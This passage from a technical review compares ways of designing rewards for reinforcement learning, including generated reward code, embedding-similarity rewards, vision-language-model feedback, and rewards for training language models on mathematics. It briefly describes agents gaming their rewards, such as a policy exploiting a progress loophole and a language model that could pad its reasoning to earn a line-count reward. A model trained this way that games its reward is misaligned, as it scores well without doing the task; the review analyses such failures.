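AI feedback also had problems. On the sweeping task, it led to a success rate of only 15% because PaliGemma, the model that judged the images, was poor at interpreting them. Further training on about 100 captioned images helped considerably. In NetHack, the researchers borrowed a set-up that divides the reward by $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has seen the observation in that episode, so the agent receives an eighth as much reward the second time it sees an observation as it does the first time.

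A prompt that discouraged repetition could replace this divisor, but only if the language model judged sequences of observations and kept giving new preferences as the agent learned. Performance collapsed when the preferences were collected beforehand. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* also lists noisy rewards and unwanted behaviour among the remaining problems of AI feedback. It therefore uses the learned reward only as a potential for shaping, so errors in the reward do less harm.

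### Reward code with and without help

In a further experiment on MetaWorld, Klissarov and colleagues varied which language model wrote the reward code and whether the code used camera images or state variables.

| Reward | Input | Model | Extra help | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Images | GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| Code | Images | GPT-4o | Expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code | State variables | GPT-4o | None | 5% |
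| Code | State variables | GPT-4o | Background knowledge | 76% |
| Code | State variables | Llama 3 70B | None | 0% |
| Code | State variables | Llama 3 70B | Background knowledge | 10% |
| AI feedback | Images | PaliGemma | None | 72% |

The background knowledge was about how the environment works. Its large effect isn't surprising, because MetaWorld describes the scene with a list of 39 numbers, and a language model can't write a reward for opening the drawer without knowing which of those numbers describe it.

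The three best results are too close to rank. Their error margins are 6 to 8 percentage points (standard errors, if the table follows the rest of the paper), so a lead of 4 or 7 points could easily be chance. The other differences are much larger. Giving GPT-4o background knowledge raised the success rate of its code by 71 points, and replacing Llama 3 with GPT-4o, with the same knowledge, raised the rate by 66. On these tasks, the choice between good code and AI feedback mattered far less than which model wrote the code and whether it was given background knowledge.

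The 72% also doesn't show how results differed between tasks. If it is an average over the same three tasks, including the 15% for sweeping, the success rates on the other two must have been close to 100%.

### Why the test doesn't rank the best versions

For the text environments, Klissarov and colleagues computed embedding similarity with a sentence encoder called paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2. It has three layers and about 17 million parameters, while the Llama 3 model in the table has 70 billion. AI feedback could use all of Llama 3's knowledge of NetHack, but the similarity reward used only the small encoder. The low scores may therefore be due more to the choice of encoder than to the use of similarity as a reward.

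For its similarity reward in NetHack, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) used a small encoder that ignores word order and is much simpler than a language model. Calling a language model for every observation would have required billions of calls.

The goal text was also poorly suited to the method. The encoder compared observations with the goal description from the other methods' prompts. For NetHack, this description includes advice such as killing monsters and collecting gold. A message that gold is on the floor may resemble this text as closely as a message that the agent has picked it up. A language model that compares the two messages can identify the better one.

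In MetaWorld, the similarity reward used CLIP. Results can depend heavily on the size of the encoder, as in the kneeling humanoid experiment, so a single CLIP result isn't enough to determine what similarity rewards can do.

Reward code was at a disadvantage too. The paper names Llama 3 as the model that wrote the rewards in the text environments, and the MetaWorld results show how badly Llama 3 could write them. The printed prompts for these environments are requests for code that "will help make progress towards the goal". They don't mention a reward or list any variables, whereas Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detailed description of the environment and advice on writing rewards.

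The researchers followed the template method of Yu and colleagues for the MetaWorld code based on state variables. That method had done clearly worse than Eureka on complex tasks.

The test shows that AI feedback was more dependable when the designer used readily available models and gave them little help. PaliGemma, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o's best code without a demonstration or background knowledge. But comparing the best versions of code rewards and similarity rewards would require testing something like Eureka, with full access to state variables, against a large encoder with a carefully worded goal.

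### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 come closer to this. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested seven MetaWorld tasks with three training runs each, and *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six with five runs each. Both used *Text2Reward* to write the reward code, and *CoRe* also used Eureka. For AI feedback, both used RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method in which a vision-language model compares pairs of camera images while the agent is learning. Both used plain cosine similarity as the embedding reward, which *CoRe* computed with CLIP and *SPEAR* with BLIP-2, another image-and-text model.

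The table shows success rates in per cent. The soccer and drawer tasks appear in both papers.

| Reward | Average, Ni | Average, Wu | Soccer, Ni | Soccer, Wu | Open drawer, Ni | Open drawer, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 4.8 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Text2Reward* | 74.2 | 63.4 | 96.7 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 34.8 |
| Eureka | 75.5 | – | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | – |
| AI feedback | 56.8 | 65.1 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 100.0 | 33.9 |

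Embedding similarity did far worse than code in both papers. Its only good result was on the window-opening task, where it reached 71.6%, slightly more than AI feedback (69.2%) but less than code (87.7%).

Whether code or AI feedback does better depends on the task. For pressing a button, code scored 53.7% and AI feedback 17.9% in tests by Wu and colleagues, and code scored 88.0% and AI feedback 0% in tests by Ni and colleagues. For hammering a nail, AI feedback scored 72.7%, while the two code methods each scored about a third.

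Ni and colleagues also tested three tasks with cloth, rope and water. On all three, AI feedback beat both code methods and embedding similarity came last. The researchers suggest that code works well for rigid objects but can't easily express goals for objects that change shape. This fits the limits described earlier, since a crumpled cloth can't be described with a few coordinates the way a drawer's position can.

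*Text2Reward* succeeded on the soccer task 96.7% of the time in Ni and colleagues' experiments, but only 8.9% of the time in Wu and colleagues'. Ni and colleagues started the arm closer to the object and gave the language model five rounds of human comments. Wu and colleagues' own system doesn't let generated code use the simulator's goal coordinates. If they applied the same rule to *Text2Reward*, the program couldn't measure how far the ball was from the goal, which would explain the failure. The difference of 88 percentage points is as large as the gap between code and AI feedback on one task, and larger than the gap on every other task in the two papers.

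With three runs per task, a single failed run can lower a task's score by 33 points and the seven-task average by almost 5. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, a sparse reward averaged 69.6%, close to the averages of the two code methods. It reached 100% on three of the seven tasks, including soccer and opening the drawer, so success on those three is weak evidence that the generated code is good.

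Wu and colleagues also used an older method, PEBBLE, to train agents on preferences calculated from MetaWorld's true reward. These preferences contained no errors, but the agents succeeded only 51.4% of the time, less often than agents trained on a vision-language model's preferences. Details such as which pairs a method compares evidently matter as much as the accuracy of the preferences.

Both papers propose systems that combine code with AI feedback and beat all the methods in the table. Their authors had little reason to make the competing methods perform as well as possible. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran two similarity rewards, based on CLIP and *RoboCLIP*, and got better results than the RL-VLM-F paper had reported for them. Its results for RL-VLM-F itself on the soccer task were worse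 than those in the RL-VLM-F paper.

The 2026 tests used basic embedding rewards, with a single goal text and no neutral baseline or competing goals. The task descriptions that Ni and colleagues list are worded like instructions, for example "to open the drawer", but Baumli and colleagues had better results with captions of the finished state. For the image-based reward models, Ni and colleagues made the robot arm transparent to help the vision-language model interpret the images. Nothing in the image then changes until the drawer moves, so the reward can't rise as the arm approaches it.

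### Stronger judges and stronger writers

Vision-language models compare images much more accurately when the images are further apart in a recording. Wu and colleagues took pairs of images from recordings of successful runs and asked five recent models which image showed more progress. When the images were at most five frames apart, the models gave no answer 75.9% of the time, and 61.5% of their answers were right. When the images were 11 to 20 frames apart, 97.1% of the answers were right, but the models still gave no answer about two thirds of the time. A method that picks pairs at random will therefore often ask about images that the model can't tell apart.

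The images that an agent produces during training may be harder to judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Ni and colleagues used, picked the right image in 41.6% of pairs, the wrong one in 15.6%, and neither in the rest, so about 73% of its picks were correct. This rose to 77% with short videos instead of single images.

Other studies suggest an advantage for visual judges trained to assess progress. *VLP* (2025) trained a vision-language model to produce preferences between robot behaviours. Agents trained with these preferences had an average success rate of 71.0%, far higher than agents trained with several embedding rewards, including CLIP's.

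*Large Reward Models* (2026) trained vision-language models to score images of robots in three ways and used the scores to improve existing policies. Each type of score led to a success rate above 55%, compared with 60.7% for a reward that used the simulator's internal data. This gap is much smaller than the one between code and similarity rewards in the MetaWorld tests, although training here started from existing policies.

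Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared several ways of adapting encoders into reward models, using the same base model, data and test environments for all of them. A simple method, the triplet loss, did best. It trains the encoder to place an example closer to a matching example than to a non-matching one. Much of the improvement reported for newer methods may therefore come from differences in data and base models rather than the training method.

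There is less evidence on using stronger models to write the reward code. Ni and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for their main results, with 20 candidate rewards per Eureka search instead of the original 80. On the hammer task, they replaced it with the stronger GPT-5.4 in the code-writing part of their own system. The success rate rose only from 54.0% to 54.7%, while the fee rose ninefold. Using a newer model for the preferences raised the success rate of the preference part from 49.3% to 62.6%. A single task can't show whether this holds generally, and the hammer task may suit reward code poorly because striking the nail with the handle also drives it in.

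Reward code works well where a program can read everything that matters. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates practice environments for agents that operate graphical interfaces, along with code that rewards the agents. The researchers compared the code's rewards with a vision-language model's judgments. The code gave at most 0.6 to 75% of the attempts that the model judged to be failures, and over 0.8 to more than 75% of those that the model judged to be successes. The code could also distinguish an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that failed at the start, while the model gave both a 0.

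### What each method costs to run

Reward code takes almost no compute to run, while an embedding reward requires running an encoder on a camera image, which a simulator first has to render.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time to score an image on one A30 graphics processor as about 5 ms with CLIP, and about 2 seconds when a vision-language model first had to describe the image in words. Their experiment with a walking robot ran for 2 million steps. Scoring every step, one image at a time, would take 2.8 hours with CLIP and 46 days with descriptions. By default they computed the reward only every 25 steps, which cuts the time to about 7 minutes with CLIP and 44 hours with descriptions.

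Ni and colleagues report the average time and model fees for one task, over all ten tasks in their study:

| Reward | Hours | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm alone | 0.97 | – |
| CLIP similarity | 2.58 | – |
| Eureka | 1.87 | $0.03 |
| *Text2Reward* | 5.73 | $0.02 |
| AI feedback (RL-VLM-F) | 6.72 | $0.79 |

CLIP added 1.61 hours. The tasks averaged about 370,000 steps, so if the system scored every step, CLIP added roughly 16 ms per step. This is three times the figure from Zhang and colleagues, but the 16 ms includes rendering and an extra phase of training, and the hardware may have differed.

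Code rewards take time because finding a good one requires repeated training runs. *Text2Reward* used five rounds of revision and a final run, and six runs of 0.97 hours each come to 5.82 hours, close to the 5.73 in the table. Training Eureka's 20 candidates at full length, one after another, would have taken about 19 hours, so the reported 1.87 hours suggest that they were trained only briefly or in parallel. If they were trained only briefly, the search may have missed reward functions that work well only after longer training.

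By these figures, CLIP adds as much time as 1.7 training runs, so a code search with two or more full runs before the final one takes longer. But the designer runs the search only once and can then train any number of policies on the same code, while CLIP adds time to the training of every new policy.

With AI feedback, querying the model takes most of the time. Wu and colleagues used a vision-language model with 78 billion parameters, which took about 30 seconds per comparison. RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 comparisons to reach a 30% success rate at opening a drawer, and the model declined to answer more than half of them. The reported total of 13.6 hours is almost exactly 1,640 times the average answering time, so it seems to leave out the agent's training. Once the comparisons are done, a small network computes the reward at each step from an image alone.

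The comparison between reward code and embedding similarity changes on a physical robot, where training is slow. Wu and colleagues trained their own system on a real arm, which needed 18,200 steps of about a second each, or more than five hours, to learn to open a drawer. A person had to close the drawer after every 50 steps. At this pace, a search over 80 reward programs would take more than 400 hours. An encoder would add only 5 ms to each one-second step, and the camera supplies the image, so nothing has to be rendered.

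## Methods that combine code with visual scoring

Reward code can use only measured quantities, and similarity scores are too coarse for exact requirements. Several teams have tried to overcome both limits by combining generated code with visual judgments. The simplest method adds the reward from the code to the visual reward. Other methods have a model write code that works on images, or divide a task into stages and reward progress through them. RDA and the system in *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) also use a vision-language model, but only to revise the code.

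### Adding the two rewards

Cui, Liu and colleagues developed GROVE to teach simulated bodies skills from short phrases such as "conduct the orchestra". Its reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a)=\omega_V R_V(s)+\omega_L R_L(s,a).$$

OpenAI's language model o1-preview writes the code for $R_L$ from the instruction, a description of the environment and a list of the body's joints. $R_V$ is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the instruction and a vector for the body's current pose. $R_V$ also replaces a task metric. If the average $R_V$ over all parallel simulations falls eight times in a row and ends below 0.1, o1-preview writes new code. The method will therefore keep code that leads to behaviour CLIP scores too highly.

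Rendering an image at every step is slow, and simulator images don't look like the photographs CLIP learned from. The researchers therefore trained a small network, Pose2CLIP, to predict CLIP's vector directly from the joint angles, so GROVE needs no images when it trains a policy. To train Pose2CLIP, they collected 1.7 million human poses, rendered each one from five viewpoints with realistic textures and lighting, and averaged the five CLIP vectors.

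This solves the problem of unrealistic images but loses the main advantage of a camera, because both parts of the reward now depend on state variables. Pose2CLIP receives only the pose, so for the instruction "running while jumping hurdles", it gives a leap the same score whether or not there is a hurdle underneath.

In the main experiment, 30 people rated motions for five instructions from 0 to 10. GROVE scored 7.92 for completing the task and 6.79 for naturalness. AnySkill, an earlier system that uses only CLIP's score, got 6.11 and 5.94. GROVE's scores were 30% and 14% higher, although the paper's abstract gives 25.7% and 22.2%. A controller trained on recordings of human motion supplied GROVE's basic movements, which probably explains some of the naturalness.

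Cui and colleagues claim that the two rewards impose "orthogonal constraints", with code enforcing physical requirements and CLIP making the motion look natural. If so, agents trained on CLIP's score alone should move more naturally than agents trained on code alone. The researchers tested each part separately:

| Reward | Completion | Naturalness | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator images | 6.11 | 5.94 | 59 |
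| Pose2CLIP | 6.79 | 5.95 | 16 |
| Code, written once | 6.62 | 5.91 | 20 |
| Code, rewritten when CLIP's score falls | 6.65 | 6.18 | 19 |
| CLIP on simulator images, with rewritten code | 6.95 | 6.29 | 47 |
| Pose2CLIP, with code written once | 7.27 | 6.74 | 7 |
| Pose2CLIP, with rewritten code (GROVE) | 7.92 | 6.79 | 7 |

Reward code written once and Pose2CLIP are almost equal on both measures. The researchers conclude that code produced more natural motion and Pose2CLIP produced motion that followed the instructions more closely, which is the reverse of the roles they propose for the two. They also found that each reward rose faster when agents trained on both, so the two seem to reward much the same behaviour.

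Combining a code reward with a visual one clearly helps, but this may simply be because both are imperfect measures of the same thing. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging the two rewards reduces the typical error by about 30%. A bad pose also has to score highly on both to get a top combined score.

Better evidence for the claim comes from a task in which a humanoid had to bow at a right angle, which code can measure exactly. GROVE scored 6.28 for completion, compared with 3.48 for Rocamonde and colleagues' CLIP reward when used with improved textures. But GROVE used Pose2CLIP as well as code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

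Training with GROVE was 8.4 times faster than training with CLIP rewards computed from simulator images. Replacing the images with Pose2CLIP made training 3.7 times faster, and adding reward code written by a language model made it a further 2.3 times faster.

As with the cup penalty, someone also has to choose how much each part of a weighted sum counts. The average CLIP similarity of the six methods in the main experiment ranged only from about 0.19 to 0.29. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on a single code term would count for about as much as that whole range.

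### Code that works on pixels

Reward code sometimes has no state variables to read. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) gives the example of robots that practise in video generated by a model. The simulator's success check needs object positions, which the video doesn't provide, so a separate method would first have to reconstruct them.

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs that extract this information from the image. They showed GPT-4 a picture of the starting scene and one of the finished task, and prompted it to name the goal, list the subtasks and write a script to check each one. One task was DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. GPT-4's scripts identified the agent as a red triangle and the door as a yellow rectangle, and counted the door as open when its outline changed from a square to a narrower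 rectangle. The agent received a reward for each completed subtask, on top of the environment's reward for success.

The researchers tested every script on two recordings of an expert and 100 recordings of random behaviour. To pass, a script had to report success in both expert recordings and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. GPT-4's first script counted the key as collected when the agent came close to it. This happened in 43% of the random recordings, so the script failed the test. The final version checked whether the key had disappeared from the image. The seven scripts for the grid tasks took 13 failed attempts in total, and a script that recognised an M-shaped block took 11.

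Random behaviour is a weak test of what a trained agent might do. On a real table, a key can disappear from the image because a robot arm covers it. If this happened in 5% of random runs, the script would pass, and the robot could then learn in training to cover the key every time.

Venuto and colleagues point out another gap, though they didn't encounter it in their experiments. Suppose the task is to put three red blocks into bowls, but the script recognises only one of them. Expert runs still pass because that block ends up in a bowl, and random runs rarely succeed. They suggest also requiring that the script first report success near the end of the expert run. This would still miss the error if the expert placed the recognised block last.

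With the extra rewards, agents solved an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey that they could not solve with the sparse reward alone. They also generally did better on two tasks with a simulated arm. For three harder robot tasks, the researchers trained no agents and only checked whether the code gave higher rewards to better policies. It did, but on two of the tasks its rewards for the two best policies barely differed.

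The researchers had also simplified the scenes by giving each type of object a fixed colour. The scripts had trouble with shadows, overlapping objects, low resolution and similar colours. In Meta-World, the robot is almost the same colour as the objects it handles. The method replaces missing state variables with a detector that GPT-4 has to write from scratch, and the detector's mistakes become mistakes in the reward.

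### Better measurements for the code

A trained vision model can do the detecting instead. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses SAM 2, a model that follows objects through a video. At the start of each run, a vision-language model lists the subgoals and judges which ones are already complete. It also writes functions that compute where an object would be if a subgoal were complete and if it were not. The system keeps 100 weighted guesses about the subgoals and updates them as SAM 2 tracks the objects. Because the guesses carry over from one step to the next, a single missed detection has little effect.

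On four simulated tasks, agents trained this way completed about as many subgoals as agents trained on the benchmark's own rewards, and more than agents trained with *Code as Reward*.

The form of the measurements also matters. Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, marked numbered points on the objects in a camera image. GPT-4o then wrote code to compute where those points should end up, and hand-written terms rewarded the robot for moving them there. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote code that described each object by its position and three rotation angles. The table shows average success rates over four tasks with shoes and books.

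| Targets set by | Points, simulation | Angles, simulation | Points, real robot | Angles, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 32% | 65% | 25% |

People did equally well whether the description gave points or angles, so the angles contained enough information. GPT-4o did far better with points, perhaps because it could see them in the picture but had to work out the angles.

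Patel and colleagues still needed a tracker and a 3D model of every object the robot moved. They made each model by filming the object from all sides. For a rigid object such as a shoe, tracking can supply the state variables that the reward code would otherwise lack. A coffee stain has no solid shape to scan, so the method can't supply those variables for it.

### Progress through stages

In PRM4RL, the system described in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o divides a long task into stages, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", and writes one function that identifies the current stage and another that measures progress within it. If the robot has completed $k$ stages and a fraction $p$ of the next, its overall progress is $\Phi(s)=k+p$. The reward is

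$$r=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\},$$

where $b$ is a bonus for success. This is potential-based shaping, so the progress function can't change which policy is best.

When agents received $\Phi$ itself as their reward at every step, their success rate rose and then fell while their total reward kept growing. The policy that held the drawer at 90% exploited the same kind of loophole. With the potential-based version, agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time at lifting an object out of a hole and at standing a peg upright. The comparison methods, including *Text2Reward*, succeeded less than 15% of the time on both tasks.

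The guarantee is useful because generated progress functions can be badly wrong. The paper gives an example for picking up an object and moving it to a goal. In the first stage, the code divides the hand's distance from the object by a supposed initial distance, but calculates both from the hand's current position. Until the object moves, the two are equal, so approaching it counts as no progress. In the third stage, the code divides the distance to the goal by the distance the object has moved. If the robot has lifted the object by 1 cm and the goal is 30 cm away, progress drops from about 1 to $2+(1-30)=-27$. In the last stage, progress is 1, although it was above 2 shortly before.

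Shaping with this function would not change which policy is best, but it could make that policy very hard to learn. The functions used in training were presumably better.

PRM4RL takes its measurements from the simulator, so it makes dense rewards easier to write but still requires state variables.

In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to divide a household task into stages, based on a list of rooms and objects from the simulator. Nova Pro, a vision-language model from Amazon, then estimates overall progress from the last two camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot receives a reward whenever the estimate exceeds its previous maximum. The researchers also tried CLIP, but its scores showed no relation to progress.

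If a false recognition produces the estimates 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot gets a large unearned reward, and then no reward for real progress until it passes 0.9. The system therefore discards any estimate that is far above the median of its neighbours. An error that lasts for many steps would pass this filter.

The researchers limit the damage by using Nova Pro only for the first 200,000 of up to 50 million training steps, to give the algorithm an initial estimate of how good each situation is. After that, the robot learns from a sparse success reward and a small bonus for choosing its actions confidently. On a task of finding and fetching objects, the robot succeeded 65.2% of the time with the sparse reward alone. The success rate rose to 68.0% with the visual estimates, 69.2% with the confidence bonus, and 70.7% with both.

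CLIP can recognise the stages of a task if it has example images. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, divided an expert's run through DoorKey into 20 stages and gave CLIP two labelled images of each. Agents rewarded for reaching later stages learned to succeed almost every time. CLIP rewards based on the final goal or on a separate text prompt for each stage both failed, so the success came from the example images. In a harder task, a humanoid never learned to stand up. The system gives no reward for images it judges unfamiliar, but this filter failed to exclude irrelevant states that looked similar to the examples.

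### A reward model trained on existing rewards

The model in *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) takes two camera images and a written goal and outputs a score, without using generated code. Two existing encoders process the images and the text, and the researchers train only a small network that combines the results. This network receives a vector for every patch of the image, so it avoids the limits of a plain similarity reward, which uses a single vector for the whole image.

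The training data come from tasks that already have dense rewards written by experts. The network is trained on pairs of moments from the same task and learns to give a higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. The training formula is essentially the one used in AI feedback, but the preferences come from existing reward functions instead of a language model. The dataset covers 24 tasks and contains 770 runs, about 169,000 steps and 810,000 images. It includes random behaviour as well as expert runs because an untrained agent spends most of its time in situations an expert never reaches.

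On new recordings of the training tasks, the model correctly ranked more than 80% of pairs whose true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. Accuracy was 93% for opening a drawer, which was a training task, but only 51%, about the same as guessing, for closing one, which the model had not been trained on. The researchers attribute the low accuracy on closing to its true reward, which is almost always zero in random runs, while the model's scores vary continuously. On expert runs alone, the model's ranking still had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking.

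The researchers then trained agents on eight of the training tasks, with a sparse success reward and the model's score as the potential for reward shaping. The agents solved several tasks that they could not solve with the sparse reward alone, but none learned the assembly task. Since all eight tasks already had expert rewards, the experiment doesn't show that the model can replace reward design for a new task.

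Krack and colleagues warn that the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply when the cameras miss part of the scene. This warning seems too pessimistic. With fixed camera settings and no random noise, the full state determines the images, so the score is still a function of the state. A hidden object makes the score less informative, but shaping with that score still doesn't change which policy is best.

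With the model, the reward doesn't need state variables, though the agents in these tests still observed them. But people must first write dense rewards for many other tasks, and the model is unlikely to learn a requirement that those rewards don't contain. The training tasks involve opening, closing, pushing and pulling things, and none requires leaving a second object undisturbed. Adding "without knocking over the cup" to the goal would therefore probably have little useful effect.

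## Generated code and similarity rewards in training language models

The agent can itself be a language model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, for example to solve mathematical problems, which again requires a reward function. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this training in terms of states and actions. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the old state to form the new one. The model usually receives a reward only once, when the answer is complete.

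When training a language model, reward code can read the whole state without sensors or a simulator. It can check an answer's format, look for a number or a required term, or run tests on a program the model has written. An embedding reward compares the answer's vector with that of a reference answer, which replaces the goal description.

### A wrong number and a correct paraphrase

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

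$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose the reference answer is "Maya has 36 pencils left" and the model writes the three answers below. The table gives each reward, with $A_i$ in brackets. The similarity scores are invented. The string match requires the exact sentence, and the number check uses only the last number.

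| Answer | Similarity | String match | Number check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maya has 36 pencils left" | 1.00 (+0.93) | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+0.71) |
| "Maya has 63 pencils left" | 0.97 (+0.46) | 0 (−0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| "36 pencils remain" | 0.85 (−1.39) | 0 (−0.71) | 1 (+0.71) |

The similarity reward makes the wrong number more likely and the correct paraphrase less likely. The string match penalizes both equally. Only the number check treats all three answers correctly, though it would reject an answer written as "three dozen".

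Text encoders have trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The embedding of the right answer was closer to that of the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is harder than comparing an answer with a reference that contains the same number, but the result suggests that embeddings contain little information about the size of numbers. Names cause similar problems. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have very similar embeddings. In its tests, counting shared words worked better than comparing embeddings.

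Exact matching is too strict for long free-form answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model has almost no chance of reproducing such an answer word for word, so nearly every attempt would receive a reward of zero.

### RLAR: choosing a reward for each question

Because no single check suits every kind of question, *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) uses GPT-5 to choose a scoring tool for each question from a growing library. If nothing in the library fits, one of two components adds a tool. CodeVerify plans up to five scoring schemes and writes the best one as a Python function. WrapLLM searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model and writes the code to run it.

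The generated functions include a numerical comparison with a tolerance, a unit-test runner, a penalty for forbidden phrases, and BLEU, a standard measure of the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Of 118 functions, 112 ran, meaning they returned a number for a made-up example. This test didn't check whether the number was right. Unlike Eureka, RLAR doesn't revise its tools after seeing training results.

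The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table shows average scores over nine tests, four of which used datasets outside the training mixture.

| Reward | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Rewards chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
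| Grades from GPT-5 | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the models before this training. RLAR's lead over training with GPT-5's grades is only 1.8 and 1.3 points, but RLAR used about a fifth of the tokens and a quarter of the GPU time. GPT-5 also graded the translations and conversations in the final tests, which probably favoured the models trained on its grades.

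Nearly two thirds of Qwen's gain came from two mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, its score rose from 32.0% to 93.7% in 80 training steps. Much of this rise may be due to formatting. GSM8K required four hash marks before the answer, while the other test required a box around it. Three of the single reward models led Qwen to use the box everywhere, and it scored 0% on GSM8K.

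Training results also depend on factors other than the reward. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 60.5% to 42.4% when it was trained on rewards chosen by people, even though the mathematics reward was the same as the test metric.

It is also unclear how much the generated code contributed. Mathematics and programming scores fell clearly when the researchers removed CodeVerify. But they also report that 96.4% of scoring calls went to learned reward models, and more than half of all calls went to a single one. That is hard to reconcile with a training mixture that was about half mathematics and programming questions. The appendix with these figures also mentions summaries and essays, so the figures may come from a different mixture.

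There is better evidence that choosing the reward model helps. On about 400 questions from a reward model benchmark, the best of 50 models picked the preferred answer 87.2% of the time. Letting GPT-5.1 choose a model for each question raised this to 90.4%, and a perfect choice each time would have raised it to 93.5%.

### Searching over rewards for mathematics

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, May 2026) applied a loop like Eureka's to GSM8K. In each of five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions. The system trained Llama-3.2-3B for 500 steps on each function, tested the trained model, and put a ranking of all the functions so far into the next prompt. The ranking contained little more than names and scores, much less than Eureka's reward reflection. The search took about 40 hours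 on one consumer graphics card.

The system added every candidate to three fixed rewards written by people. Two of these check the format and the third checks the answer, with partial credit for near misses. If the right answer is 36, an answer of 36 earns 3, 35 earns 0.9 and 63 loses 1.5.

| Rewards added to the fixed three | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 0.609 |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 0.787 |
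| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 0.795 |
| Five drawn at random | 2.4% | 0.047 |

The paper ranks rewards by F1, which it describes as a balance between correctness and format. But under the paper's definitions, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. In three training runs, the best combination had an average accuracy of 64.6%.

The best single reward depends only on the number of lines in the model's reasoning, not on its answer. The reward is 3 for three or more lines, 2 for two and 1 for one. A model could exploit this by padding its reasoning, so the researchers checked the trained model's output. Correct answers came with more lines of reasoning than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. This makes the crudest kind of padding unlikely, though it would have been more informative to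 compare this reasoning with that of a model trained without the reward.

Three other rewards ruined training, although their aims look sensible:

- A bonus for correct answers with short reasoning, largest at 30 words or fewer, left the model with almost no reasoning and 3.0% accuracy.
- A penalty for mentioning the correct answer during the reasoning taught the model to avoid the right number and then guess (5.5%).
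- A reward for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, with a penalty for anything else, cut off the longer calculations (9.4%).

Ahmadi and colleagues blame penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation doesn't fit the first case, where only correct answers received the bonus.

The test of a random combination mainly shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination. It was meant to show that the gain comes from ranking the rewards, not just from adding more of them, but the single random draw included the bonus for short reasoning. About 28% of random draws of five would contain at least one of the three ruinous rewards. The evidence that the search improved from round to round is also weak. The mean F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.632, but one collapsed reward among ten can lower a round's mean by about 0.055. The median also rose, though it dipped in the third round.

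The system ranked the rewards on the same 1,319 questions used for the paper's final results. Picking the best of 50 this way could account for a few points of the gain over the baseline, but not all 22. Formatting is a bigger uncertainty, because the main results count an answer only if it appears between the required tags. Under more lenient scoring, the result for a combination of three generated rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the larger combinations. The paper gives no lenient score for the baseline, so some of the 22 points may come from putting answers between the tags.

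### Similarity to a reference answer

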